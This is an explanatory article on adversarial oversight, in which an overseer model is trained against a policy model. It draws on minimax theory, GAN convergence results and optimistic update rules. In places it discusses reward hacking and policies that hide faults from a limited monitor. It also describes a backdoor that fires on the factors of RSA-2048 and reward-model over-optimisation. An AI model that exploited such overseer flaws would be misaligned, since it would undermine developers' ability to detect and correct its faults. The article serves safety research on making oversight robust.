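# Keeping the overseer ahead when overseer and policy are trained against each other

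## What does it mean for an overseer to stay ahead?

Adversarial oversight is a family of methods for training AI systems in which two models learn at the same time with opposed objectives. The policy carries out tasks, such as writing code or answering questions. The overseer looks for faults in the policy's output, and its findings feed back into the policy's training. Depending on the method, the overseer may be a monitor, a critic, a reward model, a discriminator or a red-team model.

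If developers build the overseer once and leave it alone, its errors remain while the policy changes. Training pushes a policy toward whatever scores well, so if an error makes some bad output score well, enough training will tend to find that output. Researchers call this reward hacking. An overseer that keeps learning can correct the error after the policy has found it or, ideally, before. But training then becomes a contest between the overseer and the policy, and the quality of the oversight depends on how well the overseer is doing in that contest.

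### Two models and one payoff

Let x stand for the policy's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and y for the overseer's. A single function f(x, y), the payoff, scores how well the overseer does against the policy. Training the policy means lowering f, and training the overseer means raising it. Mathematicians call this a minimax problem:

min over x of max over y of f(x, y)

The simplest way to train both models is gradient descent ascent, or GDA. At each step t, the policy moves a little way down the slope of the payoff and the overseer moves a little way up it:

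x(t+1) = x(t) − η ∇ₓ f(x(t), y(t))

y(t+1) = y(t) + τη ∇ᵧ f(x(t), y(t))

Here ∇ₓ f is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to x raises f fastest, and η is the policy's learning rate, which sets the size of its steps. The overseer's learning rate is τη, where τ is the timescale ratio, so with τ = 10 the overseer's learning rate is ten times the policy's. Each line only improves a model's current reply to the other model, without working out the best reply, and the other model changes in the same step.

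The reference example is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way of producing artificial images and other data. A generator G turns random noise z into a sample, such as a picture of a face. A discriminator D looks at a sample s and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. In the terms used above the generator is the policy, the discriminator is the overseer, and the payoff is

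f = E[log D(s)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E means an average, in the first term over real samples and in the second over noise. The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near 1. The second is high when it gives generated samples a probability near 0.

If a sample s has density p in the real data and density q in the generator's output, the ideal discriminator outputs D(s) = p/(p + q). This value maximizes the sample's contribution to the payoff, which is p log D(s) + q log(1 − D(s)). A picture three times as common in the real data as in the generator's output should therefore get 3/4. If the generator reproduces the real data distribution perfectly, p equals q everywhere and the ideal discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample. The payoff is then log ½ + log ½ = −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest payoff a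 generator can reach against an ideal discriminator, and that only a perfect copy of the data distribution reaches it.

That result depends on the discriminator being ideal. A policy can lower the payoff by removing its faults or by hiding them from the particular overseer it faces, and the payoff alone does not distinguish the two. Hiding faults may let a generator lower the payoff to its minimum against a poor discriminator, but not against an ideal one.

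### Three senses of "ahead"

Staying ahead of a policy can mean that the overseer is close to its best response, the strongest play available to it against the current policy. It can also mean that the overseer is the more capable model, because it is larger or has more computing time or information. Or it can mean that the overseer wins most rounds, by catching most of the attacks or spotting most of the fakes. An overseer that is ahead in one of these senses is often ahead in the others, but not always.

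The clearest example is the equilibrium of a GAN, where the discriminator plays its best response but does no better than chance. Suppose half of the real pictures show cats and half show dogs, and the generator's pictures are flawless except that 80% of them show cats. The best possible discriminator calls every cat generated and every dog real. If half the pictures it sees are real, it is right 65% of the time. If the generator then learns to draw cats and dogs equally often, the best possible discriminator is right only 50% of the time, because there are no flaws left to detect. A discriminator that had lost the ability to detect flaws would also be right 50% of the time.

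The opposite case is more dangerous. An overseer may win 95% of rounds against a clumsy policy even though a better-trained overseer would win nearly all of them. The 5% it misses are the outputs that earn the policy the most reward, so the policy's next updates will push it toward them.

An overseer's capability is also separate from how close it is to its best response. A large overseer that hasn't trained on the policy's recent outputs may be far from its best response, while a small one may be doing everything it can and still miss a great deal. The proof for GANs avoids this difficulty by letting the discriminator be any function, but a real overseer is limited to functions its network can compute. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an extreme example, in which a model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from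 a public factoring challenge. Checking the factors is easy, but nobody knew them when the essay appeared. A red-team model could search as well as any model can and never produce the input that triggers the misbehaviour, yet someone might publish the factors after the model was deployed.

Different kinds of evidence about adversarial training bear on different senses of "ahead". Mathematical results on learning rates and update rules concern best response, meaning whether y stays close to the strongest reply as x moves. They usually take the capability of both models as given. Experiments that set a small overseer against a large policy, or put a trained critic before a weaker judge, test how much capability matters. Attack success rates and detection rates measure how often each side wins a round. Practical experience with GANs is mostly evidence about best response, although engineers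 usually watched the discriminator's score during training.

Of the three, best response has the closest link to the theory. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to that of the real data if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and the generator then makes a small enough improvement. The proof assumes that training can adjust the generator's distribution directly, whereas training a neural network adjusts its parameters. In practice, they did not train the discriminator to its optimum at each step, because that would have required too much computation and led to overfitting on a finite data set. They instead alternated k discriminator steps with one generator step, using k = 1 in their experiments. They argued that the discriminator stays near its optimum as long as the generator changes slowly enough. Most later ideas about keeping an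 overseer ahead are versions of this condition.

### Who plays which role

In a GAN, the training program draws each sample from either the data or the generator, so it can label every sample correctly. Nobody has an equivalent label for whether a long piece of code contains subtle sabotage. Four setups are common in oversight, and they differ in where they get this missing label.

| Setup | Policy | Overseer | Source of ground truth |
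|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor against policy | A model that carries out tasks | A monitor that reads its actions and flags suspicious ones | Misbehaviour that developers planted, or cases that people audited |
| Critic against generator, before a judge | A generator that proposes an answer | A critic that argues that the answer is wrong | The judge's ruling, or an answer key where one exists |
| Red-team model against defender | A defender that responds to any input | A red-team model that searches for inputs on which the defender misbehaves | A classifier or person that decides whether a response was unacceptable |
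| Reward model against policy | A model that produces outputs for scoring | A reward model that scores them | People's preferences between outputs |

A monitor has reliable labels mainly for the kinds of misbehaviour that developers thought to plant. It may therefore be at its best response to the planted cases but far from it on other misbehaviour.

Using a critic moves much of the difficulty to the judge. The best-known design is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two agents by self-play in a zero-sum game. The agents take turns making short statements, and a human then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Both debaters come from the same training, so neither is meant to be more capable than the other. When identical copies debate, each side wins half the rounds on average, whether or not the winning arguments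 are honest. The capability gap to worry about is between the debaters and the judge.

Another problem with the red-team setup is that the failures of most concern may be rare. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* illustrates this with a simple calculation. It assumes that each round is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of unacceptable behaviour, and that every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. After n clean rounds in training, the probability of at least one failure in the next m rounds is then m/(n + m + 1). For a million clean rounds followed by a million rounds in use, this is about one half. This is the favourable case, since it assumes that the model cannot tell training from use. The essay proposes relaxing the red-team model's job so that it only has to describe a situation ("an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048"), and an overseer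 then estimates how likely the defender is to misbehave there.

A reward model fits the minimax picture least well. It is trained to match people's preferences, which is not quite the same as being trained to beat the policy, and even a perfectly trained reward model will reproduce people's mistakes. Developers also usually freeze it while the policy trains, which allows over-optimisation, where the policy's score keeps rising while the quality of its outputs falls. The two are trained against each other only when developers retrain the reward model on the policy's new outputs.

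### Where the worry comes from

The argument that an overseer should be stronger than the agent it trains goes back to essays that Christiano wrote in the mid-2010s. He imagined an agent that learns from rewards between 0 and 1, set by an evaluator that is smarter than the agent, makes good decisions and can spend as much effort as it likes on each case. He asked how the evaluator should set the rewards so that the agent's best strategy is also to make good decisions. If the evaluator knows more than the agent about what is good, the agent's best prediction of the evaluator's verdict is also its best prediction of what is good. If the agent knows more, the two predictions differ, and training favours whatever earns the better verdict.

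Christiano's example shows why being smarter may not be enough. An agent asked for an original drawing might copy an existing picture with a few changes. The agent needs to have seen only that picture, but the evaluator may have to consider every existing picture to detect the copying. The agent's advantage comes from the computation that produced the drawing, which is evidence about the drawing that the evaluator lacks, and not from general ability. A GAN-style discriminator would have the same problem. Christiano's hopes therefore depended on the overseer both being smarter than the agent and having some access to how the agent reached its output.

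One objection is that the policy need not be the source of the attack. Training searches for outputs that score well, and it may settle on one that triggers a flaw in the overseer even though nothing in the policy's reasoning is about deceiving anyone. An overseer that reads this reasoning would find nothing suspicious. Defenders of the approach replied that training changes a model slowly and continuously, so a recent version, given extra computing time and human help, should always be able to check the current one. This seems plausible for gradient descent as developers now use it, but it depends on how fast the policy changes as much as on how intelligent the overseer is. Christiano also noted that if the overseer is ten times as expensive to run as the policy, it has to run less than a tenth as often to keep it from dominating the total cost, which leaves most of the policy's outputs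 unchecked.

In 2022, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and another participant debated whether the problems of GANs carry over to this setting, in forum comments on Barak and Edelman's essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. Barak granted that models trained jointly, as in a GAN, could collapse into an undesirable equilibrium, but called this well understood. The other participant disagreed, arguing that how such a system collapses depends on how developers divide up the task and how well people can evaluate one AI with the help of another's adversarial questioning, and that GANs offer little guidance on either. Barak then clarified that people understood that the problem exists, not how to solve it. He said that a supervisor model and the model it supervises could drift together toward outputs that nobody would call good, and he preferred concrete, measurable goals to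 a game in which one model earns reward for each bug it finds in another's code.

Others doubted that the comparison with GANs was so discouraging. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that larger GANs, such as the image generator BigGAN, might already have overcome the best-known failure, in which the generator stops reproducing some of the variety in its training data. Another commenter noted that the standard experiments on over-optimisation trained the reward model only on samples from the original policy, whereas a GAN's discriminator constantly gets new ones. This commenter expected less over-optimisation where the overseer keeps up. The disagreement was hard to settle at the time because the evidence on both sides came from image generators, game-playing programs and frozen reward models, not from pairs of language models trained against each other.

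The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models and funds safety research, has since stated part of the question mathematically. Its research agenda page *Learning Theory* asks for a critical learning rate that guarantees debate training will converge to an equilibrium in which honesty is the best strategy. AISI says it knows of no prior work on this question. It matters because many safety arguments for debate describe what happens at equilibrium, and, as AISI notes, such guarantees hold only if training gets close enough to one.

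The question has two requirements: training must converge, and honesty must be the best strategy at the point where it converges. A learning rate can directly help only with the first. The second depends on the rules of the debate and on the judge. If the judge is easy to mislead, a well-chosen learning rate could bring the debaters to a dishonest equilibrium more reliably. Self-play debate is convenient because there is only one learning rate to find. If the critic and generator are separate models, there are two, and convergence may depend on the ratio τ of the two rates as well as on their size.

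## What is the training supposed to converge to?

Ordinary training aims for a minimum of the loss, where no small change to the parameters lowers it further. The closest counterpart for two models trained against each other is a Nash equilibrium, a pair in which neither model can improve its own objective by changing alone. Such a pair does not always exist, and when it doesn't, the outcome depends on which model is optimized in response to the other.

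### Who answers last

The order of play makes no difference if the payoff f is convex in the policy's parameters x (shaped like a bowl) and concave in the overseer's parameters y (shaped like an upturned bowl). By the minimax theorem, min over x of max over y of f then equals max over y of min over x of f, under mild conditions. Neural networks rarely produce such payoffs. For other payoffs the two values can differ, and any difference favours the player who chooses second, because that player can see what the other has done.

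Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, illustrate the problem with a very small game. The policy chooses a number x, the overseer chooses a number y, and the payoff is

f(x, y) = sin(x + y)

If the policy chooses first, the overseer can answer any x with y = π/2 − x, which makes the payoff sin(x + y) equal to 1, its highest possible value. If the overseer chooses first, the policy can answer with x = −π/2 − y, which makes the payoff −1, its lowest possible value. No pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, because the overseer can raise any payoff below 1 and the policy can lower a payoff of 1. There is still no equilibrium if each player can make only small changes. At a peak of the sine, the policy gains from any small change, and at a trough, the overseer does. Everywhere else, either player can gain from a small change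 in the right direction.

In this game, the player who responds last wins completely, even though the two players are equally capable. Each controls one number, and both numbers affect the payoff in the same way.

When both models learn at once, the outcome depends on their relative learning speeds rather than on which one moves first. One step of GDA changes x + y by (τ − 1)η cos(x + y). With small steps, the sum therefore moves to a peak of sin(x + y) if the overseer learns faster (τ > 1) and to a trough if the policy does (τ < 1). If they learn equally fast, the sum stays where it started while x and y drift in opposite directions forever.

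Randomising removes the advantage of answering last if the second player sees only the other's probabilities and not the actual choice. In the example, a player who picks an angle uniformly from the full circle makes the average payoff 0, whatever the other does. More generally, the minimax theorem holds for random choices if the payoff is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded. For oversight, randomising would mean training a population of policies instead of one. Jin and colleagues proved that a finite population can come close to the ideal mixture, but the population size their proof requires grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the overseer. A smaller population may be enough, but with a large language model as overseer, the size the proof requires is far beyond what anyone could train.

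### Two kinds of local solution

Jin and colleagues argue that most adversarial training is a game played in sequence. The point of training a GAN is to find a generator that does well against whatever discriminator comes next. The quantity that matters is then

φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y)

which is the policy's score against its strongest overseer. A policy with the lowest possible φ always exists if f is continuous and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set. Finding it is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm does so in a reasonable time on every problem. Developers therefore have to settle for a local solution, and there are two main candidates.

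A local Nash equilibrium is a pair (x*, y*) of policy and overseer at which neither can gain by changing slightly while the other stays fixed. A local minimax point also requires y* to be the overseer's best choice among nearby ones, but the policy must be unable to gain from a small change once the overseer has switched to its best nearby choice in response.

Second derivatives separate the two. Suppose each model has one parameter, and both slopes are zero at the point in question. Let a = ∂²f/∂x², b = ∂²f/∂x∂y and c = ∂²f/∂y². Sufficient conditions are then:

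Local Nash equilibrium: c < 0 and a > 0

Local minimax point: c < 0 and a − b²/c > 0

The extra term comes from the overseer's reply. If the policy moves by a small amount d, the overseer's best reply is to move by −(b/c)d, and the payoff changes by ½(a − b²/c)d². Since c is negative, −b²/c is never negative, so the overseer's reply never makes the policy's move more attractive. Any point that meets the Nash condition therefore also meets the minimax condition. With many parameters, a, b and c become matrices, and the conditions require the corresponding matrices to be positive or negative definite.

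At (0, 0), the function f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², also from Jin and colleagues, has a = −2, b = 5 and c = −2. It fails the Nash condition there but meets the minimax condition, because a − b²/c = 10.5. If the overseer stays at y = 0, the policy can lower the payoff to −x² by moving away from 0. If the overseer responds with y = 2.5x, the same move raises the payoff to 5.25x². The peaks of sin(x + y) are also local minimax points, but borderline ones (a − b²/c = 0), because every policy does equally badly against an overseer that responds.

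The local minimax point is a better training target for oversight than a Nash equilibrium, because developers want to know how the policy performs under the best available scrutiny, and they can keep updating the overseer. The Nash condition also requires that the policy can't gain by changing while the overseer stays fixed. If that held, developers could freeze the overseer and keep training the policy, at least for small changes. But requiring it would rule out policies like x = 0 in the last example, which is the best possible policy against an overseer that responds to it.

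But the assurance lasts only as long as the overseer keeps adapting to the policy. Deployment can reverse the order in which they move. If developers fix a monitor and then train the policy further against it, the monitor moves first and the policy responds. The developers would then need a monitor that does well against the policy's best response. This is a max-min problem, and a monitor taken from a local minimax point may do badly at it. The order is more favourable when developers release a defender to the public, because the defender is fixed and attackers adapt to it, as the red-team model did in training.

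A local minimax point also gives no guarantee against overseers that are very different from the current one. Jin and colleagues give the example f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos(y), with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π. We can think of y = π and y = −π as two attacks. At x = 0 both score 1, and moving x in either direction weakens one attack and strengthens the other, so x = 0 is the best policy. But training will not stay there. Against an overseer that uses the attack at π, the policy gains by lowering x. If the overseer makes only small adjustments, the policy moves all the way to x = −1, where the overseer's attack scores about 0.39. Neither model can then improve by small steps, but the other attack would score about 1.65, so the policy is worse than it was at x = 0.

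Jin and colleagues proved that the best policy belongs to a local minimax point if every local maximum for the overseer is also a global one and the payoff curves downward strongly enough around it. Without a condition like this, some payoffs have no local minimax point.

Whether GDA will find a local minimax point that does exist is a separate matter, and it depends on the timescale ratio τ.

### Games with nowhere to settle

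The GAN equilibrium that Goodfellow and colleagues described exists only if the generator can match the data exactly. In practice the data are a finite training set, so a generator that matched them exactly would have memorised them. Engineers deliberately restrict generators in ways that prevent this.

Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, studied GANs in which no available generator can match the data. In their main theorem, the real data follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation above 1. The generator can shift and reshape standard normal noise but cannot stretch it, so its output is always too narrow. They proved that the original GAN game then has no Nash equilibrium. Under somewhat different conditions on the discriminator, the same is true of two popular variants based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move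 to turn one distribution into another.

A one-dimensional example shows why. The best generator centres its output on the data. The ideal discriminator against it gives higher scores to outlying samples, because real data are more common there than generated samples. If the discriminator is then held fixed, the generator can raise its score by shifting all its output to one side, even though this makes the output less like the data. The discriminator then has to lower its scores on that side, and the two never settle.

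The result depends on how the generator falls short. If its output is always at least as wide as standard normal noise and the data are narrower, the two Wasserstein variants do have a Nash equilibrium. In oversight, the policy normally cannot fully meet the standard, since no coding model writes flawless code on every task. Developers therefore cannot assume that a Nash equilibrium exists. Farnia and Ozdaglar's measurements also suggest that even successful GAN training stops at points that are not Nash equilibria.

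The proximal equilibrium is an alternative in which the discriminator re-optimises before the generator's gain is assessed, but is penalised for moving far. As *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) describes, a very large weight on this penalty holds the discriminator in place and recovers the Nash equilibrium, while a weight near zero lets it re-optimise freely, as in the sequential game. Applied to oversight, the weight would express how much a stable outcome depends on retraining the overseer.

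Even where a good solution exists, training may not reach it. *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) analyses a broad family of methods that includes GDA, versions of it that update the two models in turn or give one of them several steps, and update rules designed to stop cycling. When the noise in the gradients averages out to zero and the learning rates shrink gradually towards zero, all these methods eventually follow the same continuous motion. If that motion has an attracting cycle, training that starts close enough to the cycle converges to it with high probability, even though no point on it is an equilibrium of any kind.

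One of their examples is f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4), with ε as small as 0.01. Without the ε term, some of the anti-cycling rules spiral in to the solution at (0, 0). With it, all the methods can get stuck circling the solution at a distance of about 1.15. Another example has a stable solution near (0.08, 0.4), but an unstable cycle around it pushes training away, so noisy training is very unlikely to reach the solution. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which is standard in GAN training, failed on both examples.

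*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that no "reasonable" algorithm, however clever, can succeed on every game. An algorithm is reasonable if it stops only where both models' gradients are zero and avoids points where each model would gain by moving in any direction. Letcher constructed a game whose only zero-gradient point is one that a reasonable algorithm must avoid. Such an algorithm can therefore never settle in this game, and must either cycle forever or run off to infinite losses.

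In Letcher's game each player has a loss of its own plus a part in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Oversight often has this form, since the policy usually earns reward for the task as well as for satisfying the overseer. For games that are purely zero-sum, Letcher proved something narrower. In the game

f(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

a list of existing methods, including several designed to prevent cycling, almost surely neither settle nor diverge when their learning rates are small. Adding a good solution to the general game does not rescue it either, because the region from which training reaches that solution can be as small as one likes.

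When a single model trains with small enough steps, its loss falls steadily, which makes it useful for monitoring progress. Letcher showed that in these games, no continuous measure can do the same for a reasonable algorithm whose parameters stay bounded.

### How hard it is to find an equilibrium

Developers could ask for less: a pair from which neither model can gain more than a small amount ε by moving a small distance δ. Such a pair always exists if δ is small enough given ε and how sharply the payoff curves, but it may not exist if δ is large. For example, the payoff (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1, has no exact equilibrium, because the policy always gains by matching the overseer and the overseer always gains by moving away.

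Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, proved that finding such a pair is PPAD-complete, even where one must exist. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Its best-known member is finding a Nash equilibrium in a finite game.

They also proved that a method that can only compute the payoff's value and gradient at chosen points may need a number of computations that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This result doesn't rely on any unproven belief about PPAD. By contrast, gradient descent can find an approximate local minimum of a single loss with a number of computations roughly proportional to 1/ε.

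The gap arises because there is no measure of progress when one model lowers the payoff and the other raises it. The same values keep recurring, and the training path can close into a loop. By contrast, when one model lowers a loss, or two models lower it together, the loss falls along the path and shows how far the search has come.

The 2020 proof needed joint constraints, under which one player's choice restricts what the other may choose. This limits how well it applies to oversight, because a policy and an overseer normally have separate parameters and no such link. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that the problem can be hard even for very simple payoffs that are linear in each player's choice, but it still assumed joint constraints.

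*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) studies symmetric games, in which swapping the players' choices flips the sign of the payoff. It proves that finding an equilibrium in which both players make the same choice is PPAD-complete, even when the payoffs are quadratic and neither player's choice restricts the other's options. If both players start with the same parameters and follow the same deterministic rule, their parameters stay identical, so they can reach only this kind of equilibrium. Unless all PPAD problems can be solved quickly, no such rule converges quickly on every symmetric game. Self-play debate is similar, but it involves random sampling, which the theorem doesn't cover. Letting the players differ doesn't solve the problem in general, because it is NP-hard to tell whether an equilibrium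 with clearly different choices exists.

*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) settled the general case by showing that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player has its own constraints, even if these only keep every parameter between 0 and 1. Neural network parameters often have no fixed limits, but according to *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization* (2020), hardness results of this type usually carry over to problems without constraints.

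### From worst cases to a training run

These theorems show that bad payoffs exist, but not that a given pair of language models has one. The payoffs in Bernasconi and Castiglioni's proof encode logic circuits, and Letcher chose a polynomial whose only zero-gradient point is bad. Letcher says it is an open question whether such cycles arise in GANs. Hsieh and colleagues say the same, and add that they are not presenting cycles as the main cause of failed GAN training.

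Developers train very large single networks successfully even though finding the lowest possible loss is NP-hard in general, which is a reason for some optimism about training two models against each other. But gradient descent on a single model is guaranteed to reach an approximate zero-gradient point quickly if the loss is reasonably smooth, and there is no such guarantee for two opposed models. Evidence that a particular run has settled must therefore come from that run or from special features of its payoff.

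Jin and colleagues proved that if the overseer comes within ε of its best possible response before every policy update, the policy approaches a point where φ is nearly flat. One part of the remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, and another is proportional to ε. The difficulty is then in finding the overseer's response, which must be nearly the best overall, not just the best nearby. Small steps can find such a response if the payoff is concave in the overseer's parameters, but that is a strong assumption for a neural network.

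Good oversight may not require convergence. An overseer could stay close to its best response to the current policy even if the policy never settles, and developers might accept that as long as they can choose a good moment to stop training.

AISI has asked for a critical learning rate for debate, but no learning rate makes a reasonable algorithm converge in Letcher's general game. A guarantee for debate would therefore have to rely on some property of debates that this game lacks.

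## Why do the two models chase each other, and which updates stop it?

Gradient descent ascent can fail even when the payoff is simple and has a good equilibrium. The standard example is

f(x, y) = xy

Suppose the policy answers questions, and x measures how far its confidence departs from what the evidence supports. The answers are overconfident if x is positive, hedge too much if x is negative, and have the right confidence if x = 0. The overseer sets a penalty y on confidence, and a negative y penalises hedging. The payoff is positive when the overseer penalises the fault the policy has, and negative when it penalises the opposite fault. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). In the game sin(x + y), the order of play decided which model won, but here the payoff is linear in each of x and y, and the order makes no difference. The only difficulty is reaching the equilibrium.

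### One lap of the circle

The slope of the payoff is y in the policy's direction and x in the overseer's. If both models take very small steps, they follow

dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x

At first the policy is overconfident and the overseer has no penalty, so x = 1 and y = 0. The overseer begins to penalise confidence, and the policy becomes less confident. When x reaches 0 the policy's confidence is right, but y has just reached its highest value, so the penalty pushes the policy into hedging. The overseer now reduces its penalty, but x has fallen to −1 by the time the penalty is gone. Then the overseer starts to penalise hedging, and the same thing happens in the other direction. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², changes at the rate 2x(−y) + 2y(x) = 0, so the two models circle the equilibrium forever at the same distance.

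Actual training takes steps of a definite size. If both models update at once with learning rate η, the new squared distance is

(x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Each step follows the tangent and lands slightly outside the circle. With η = 0.1, the distance from the center grows by a factor of √1.01 per step, so after 100 steps, or roughly a lap and a half, it is about 1.64 times as large. Halving the learning rate and taking twice as many steps reduces the growth to a factor of about 1.28, but no constant learning rate removes it.

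The models can also take turns, so that the overseer responds to the policy's new position. When η is below 2, this keeps x² + y² − ηxy constant, so the path is an ellipse. Starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.1, the distance from the origin stays within 3% of its initial value and doesn't converge to zero. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) proves that in bilinear games generally, where the payoff is linear in each model's parameters, simultaneous updates diverge, alternating updates can cycle, and neither converges.

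### What the overseer forgets

When x reaches −1, the overseer's penalty on overconfidence has fallen to zero from its level a quarter of a lap earlier. After another quarter of a lap, the overseer penalises hedging so strongly that it in effect rewards overconfidence. The policy then becomes overconfident again, and the overseer has to learn to penalise overconfidence again.

This is hard to detect from the payoff, which swings between ½ and −½ twice in each cycle. A fall may mean either that the policy has improved or that the overseer is penalising the wrong thing. Playing current models against saved older ones is a better test.

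A cycle is also easy to miss in the theory, because many classical results concern averages over training. Over a full lap on xy, x and y both average 0, which is the equilibrium. But developers deploy the last iterate, and if they save the policy at a random moment on a circle of radius 1, its parameter is on average about 0.64 from its equilibrium value.

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) shows that the problem arises under a broad class of learning rules, in which players favour the actions that have worked best so far, with a penalty that discourages committing fully to one. Suppose a policy hides a fault in one of two files and a monitor has time to read only one. At equilibrium, each picks a file at random. The paper proves that in zero-sum games like this one, where the equilibrium gives every action some probability, almost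 every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This is called Poincaré recurrence.

Their proof treats learning as continuous in time and rests on two properties. If we track each player's accumulated payoff differences between actions, a cloud of starting points keeps its volume as it moves, so it cannot shrink to a point. Some quantity also stays constant along each path, as x² + y² does when the payoff is xy. The result holds even if the two players use different penalties. The players never settle even though they do well by the usual measure of performance, regret, which is how much worse a player has done on average than the best single strategy in hindsight. Regret in these games falls in proportion to 1/t. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extended such results to a large class of games that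 are not convex-concave.

There are two ways to deploy the average policy, and both have problems. One is to keep every version of the policy and pick one at random for each task. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, point out that storing and running all past versions of a large language model is impractical. It would also help little in the confidence example, because users would get a mixture of overconfident and evasive answers, with hardly any good ones. The other way is to average the parameters. That works on xy, but a neural network with averaged parameters need not behave like the average of the networks. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, considered parameter averaging unsuitable for GANs because the theory behind it assumes a convex-concave payoff.

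### The same circle in a GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, found the xy game inside the smallest possible GAN. In their Dirac-GAN, every real sample is the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator scores a sample s as ψs, where a higher score means that the sample looks more like a generated one. Apart from a constant, the payoff is

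f(θ, ψ) = −log(1 + exp(−ψθ))

which rises with the product ψθ. Near the equilibrium at (0, 0) it behaves like xy at half strength. In continuous time θ² + ψ² stays constant. With simultaneous updates the distance from the equilibrium grows at every learning rate, and with alternating updates they observed stable cycles.

They explain the circling by the discriminator's slope, ψ. While θ is positive, ψ keeps rising, so the discriminator rates positive numbers as more and more likely to be fake and pushes the generator towards 0. When the generator gets there, ψ is at its highest and pushes it straight past. Even if the generator starts exactly at 0, nothing pulls ψ back to 0, because every slope then gives the same payoff, making every discriminator a best response to a perfect generator. An overseer can therefore be ahead in the best-response sense and still push a faultless policy into a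 fault.

Mescheder and colleagues argue that this behavior is typical of image data and not limited to one-number GANs. Realistic images make up a very thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. A discriminator can have a steep slope in directions that lead away from that part, and no training example corrects it. Earlier proofs that GAN training converges near its equilibrium assumed that the data spread over the whole space, an assumption the Dirac-GAN was designed to violate.

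One remedy is a gradient penalty, which penalizes the discriminator for steep slopes at real or generated samples. For the objective xy, a penalty of strength γ changes the overseer's update to dy/dt = x − γy, and the squared distance to equilibrium then falls at the rate 2γy². With γ = 0.5 and simultaneous updates of step size 0.1, less than a fifth of the distance is left after 100 steps.

Whether training converges also depends on the slope the penalty targets. Mescheder and colleagues proved that penalties that push the slope towards 0 make training converge locally. A popular alternative, WGAN-GP, pushes the slope towards 1, and it does not always converge if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step. In the Dirac-GAN, the slope has to be 0 at equilibrium, so a penalty aimed at 1 pushes it away from that value. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN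 Baseline* (2025) reports that training with a newer GAN objective also runs in circles without regularisation, but converges locally with gradient penalties when the learning rate is small enough.

### Responding to the next move

On xy, each model responds to where the other model is now, when it would do better to respond to where the other is about to be. Suppose each could use the gradient at the next position:

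x(t+1) = x(t) − η y(t+1)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η x(t+1)

Solving these two equations shows that each step divides the squared distance by 1 + η², whereas simultaneous GDA multiplies it by that factor. With η = 0.1, 100 steps reduce the distance to about 61% of its starting value. This update is called the proximal point method. It is impractical for neural networks because it needs the gradient at parameters that training has not yet reached, but two methods can estimate that gradient with little computation.

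The extragradient method, which Korpelevich proposed in 1976, takes a trial step to find out. Both models make an ordinary GDA step to a trial position (x′, y′). They compute their gradients there, go back to where they started, and take the real step with the new gradients:

x(t+1) = x(t) − η ∇ₓ f(x′, y′)

y(t+1) = y(t) + η ∇ᵧ f(x′, y′)

From (1, 0) with η = 0.1, plain GDA moves to (1, 0.1). The policy stays put because the overseer's penalty was still 0. Extragradient uses (1, 0.1) only as a trial position. The penalty there is 0.1, so the real step goes to (0.99, 0.1), which is slightly inside the circle instead of slightly outside it. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which again leaves about 0.61 of the distance after 100 steps. Each step requires two gradient computations.

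Optimistic gradient descent ascent saves the second computation by guessing. It assumes that the gradient will change in the next step by as much as it did in the last one. If g(t) is the current gradient, the guess is g(t) + [g(t) − g(t−1)], or 2g(t) − g(t−1). The update is then

x(t+1) = x(t) − 2η ∇ₓ f(x(t), y(t)) + η ∇ₓ f(x(t−1), y(t−1))

y(t+1) = y(t) + 2η ∇ᵧ f(x(t), y(t)) − η ∇ᵧ f(x(t−1), y(t−1))

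In the confidence example, when the policy's overconfidence is shrinking, the overseer is updated as if it will shrink further. The overseer therefore eases off early, and the policy overshoots by less. Popov published this rule in 1980, and GAN researchers later rediscovered it.

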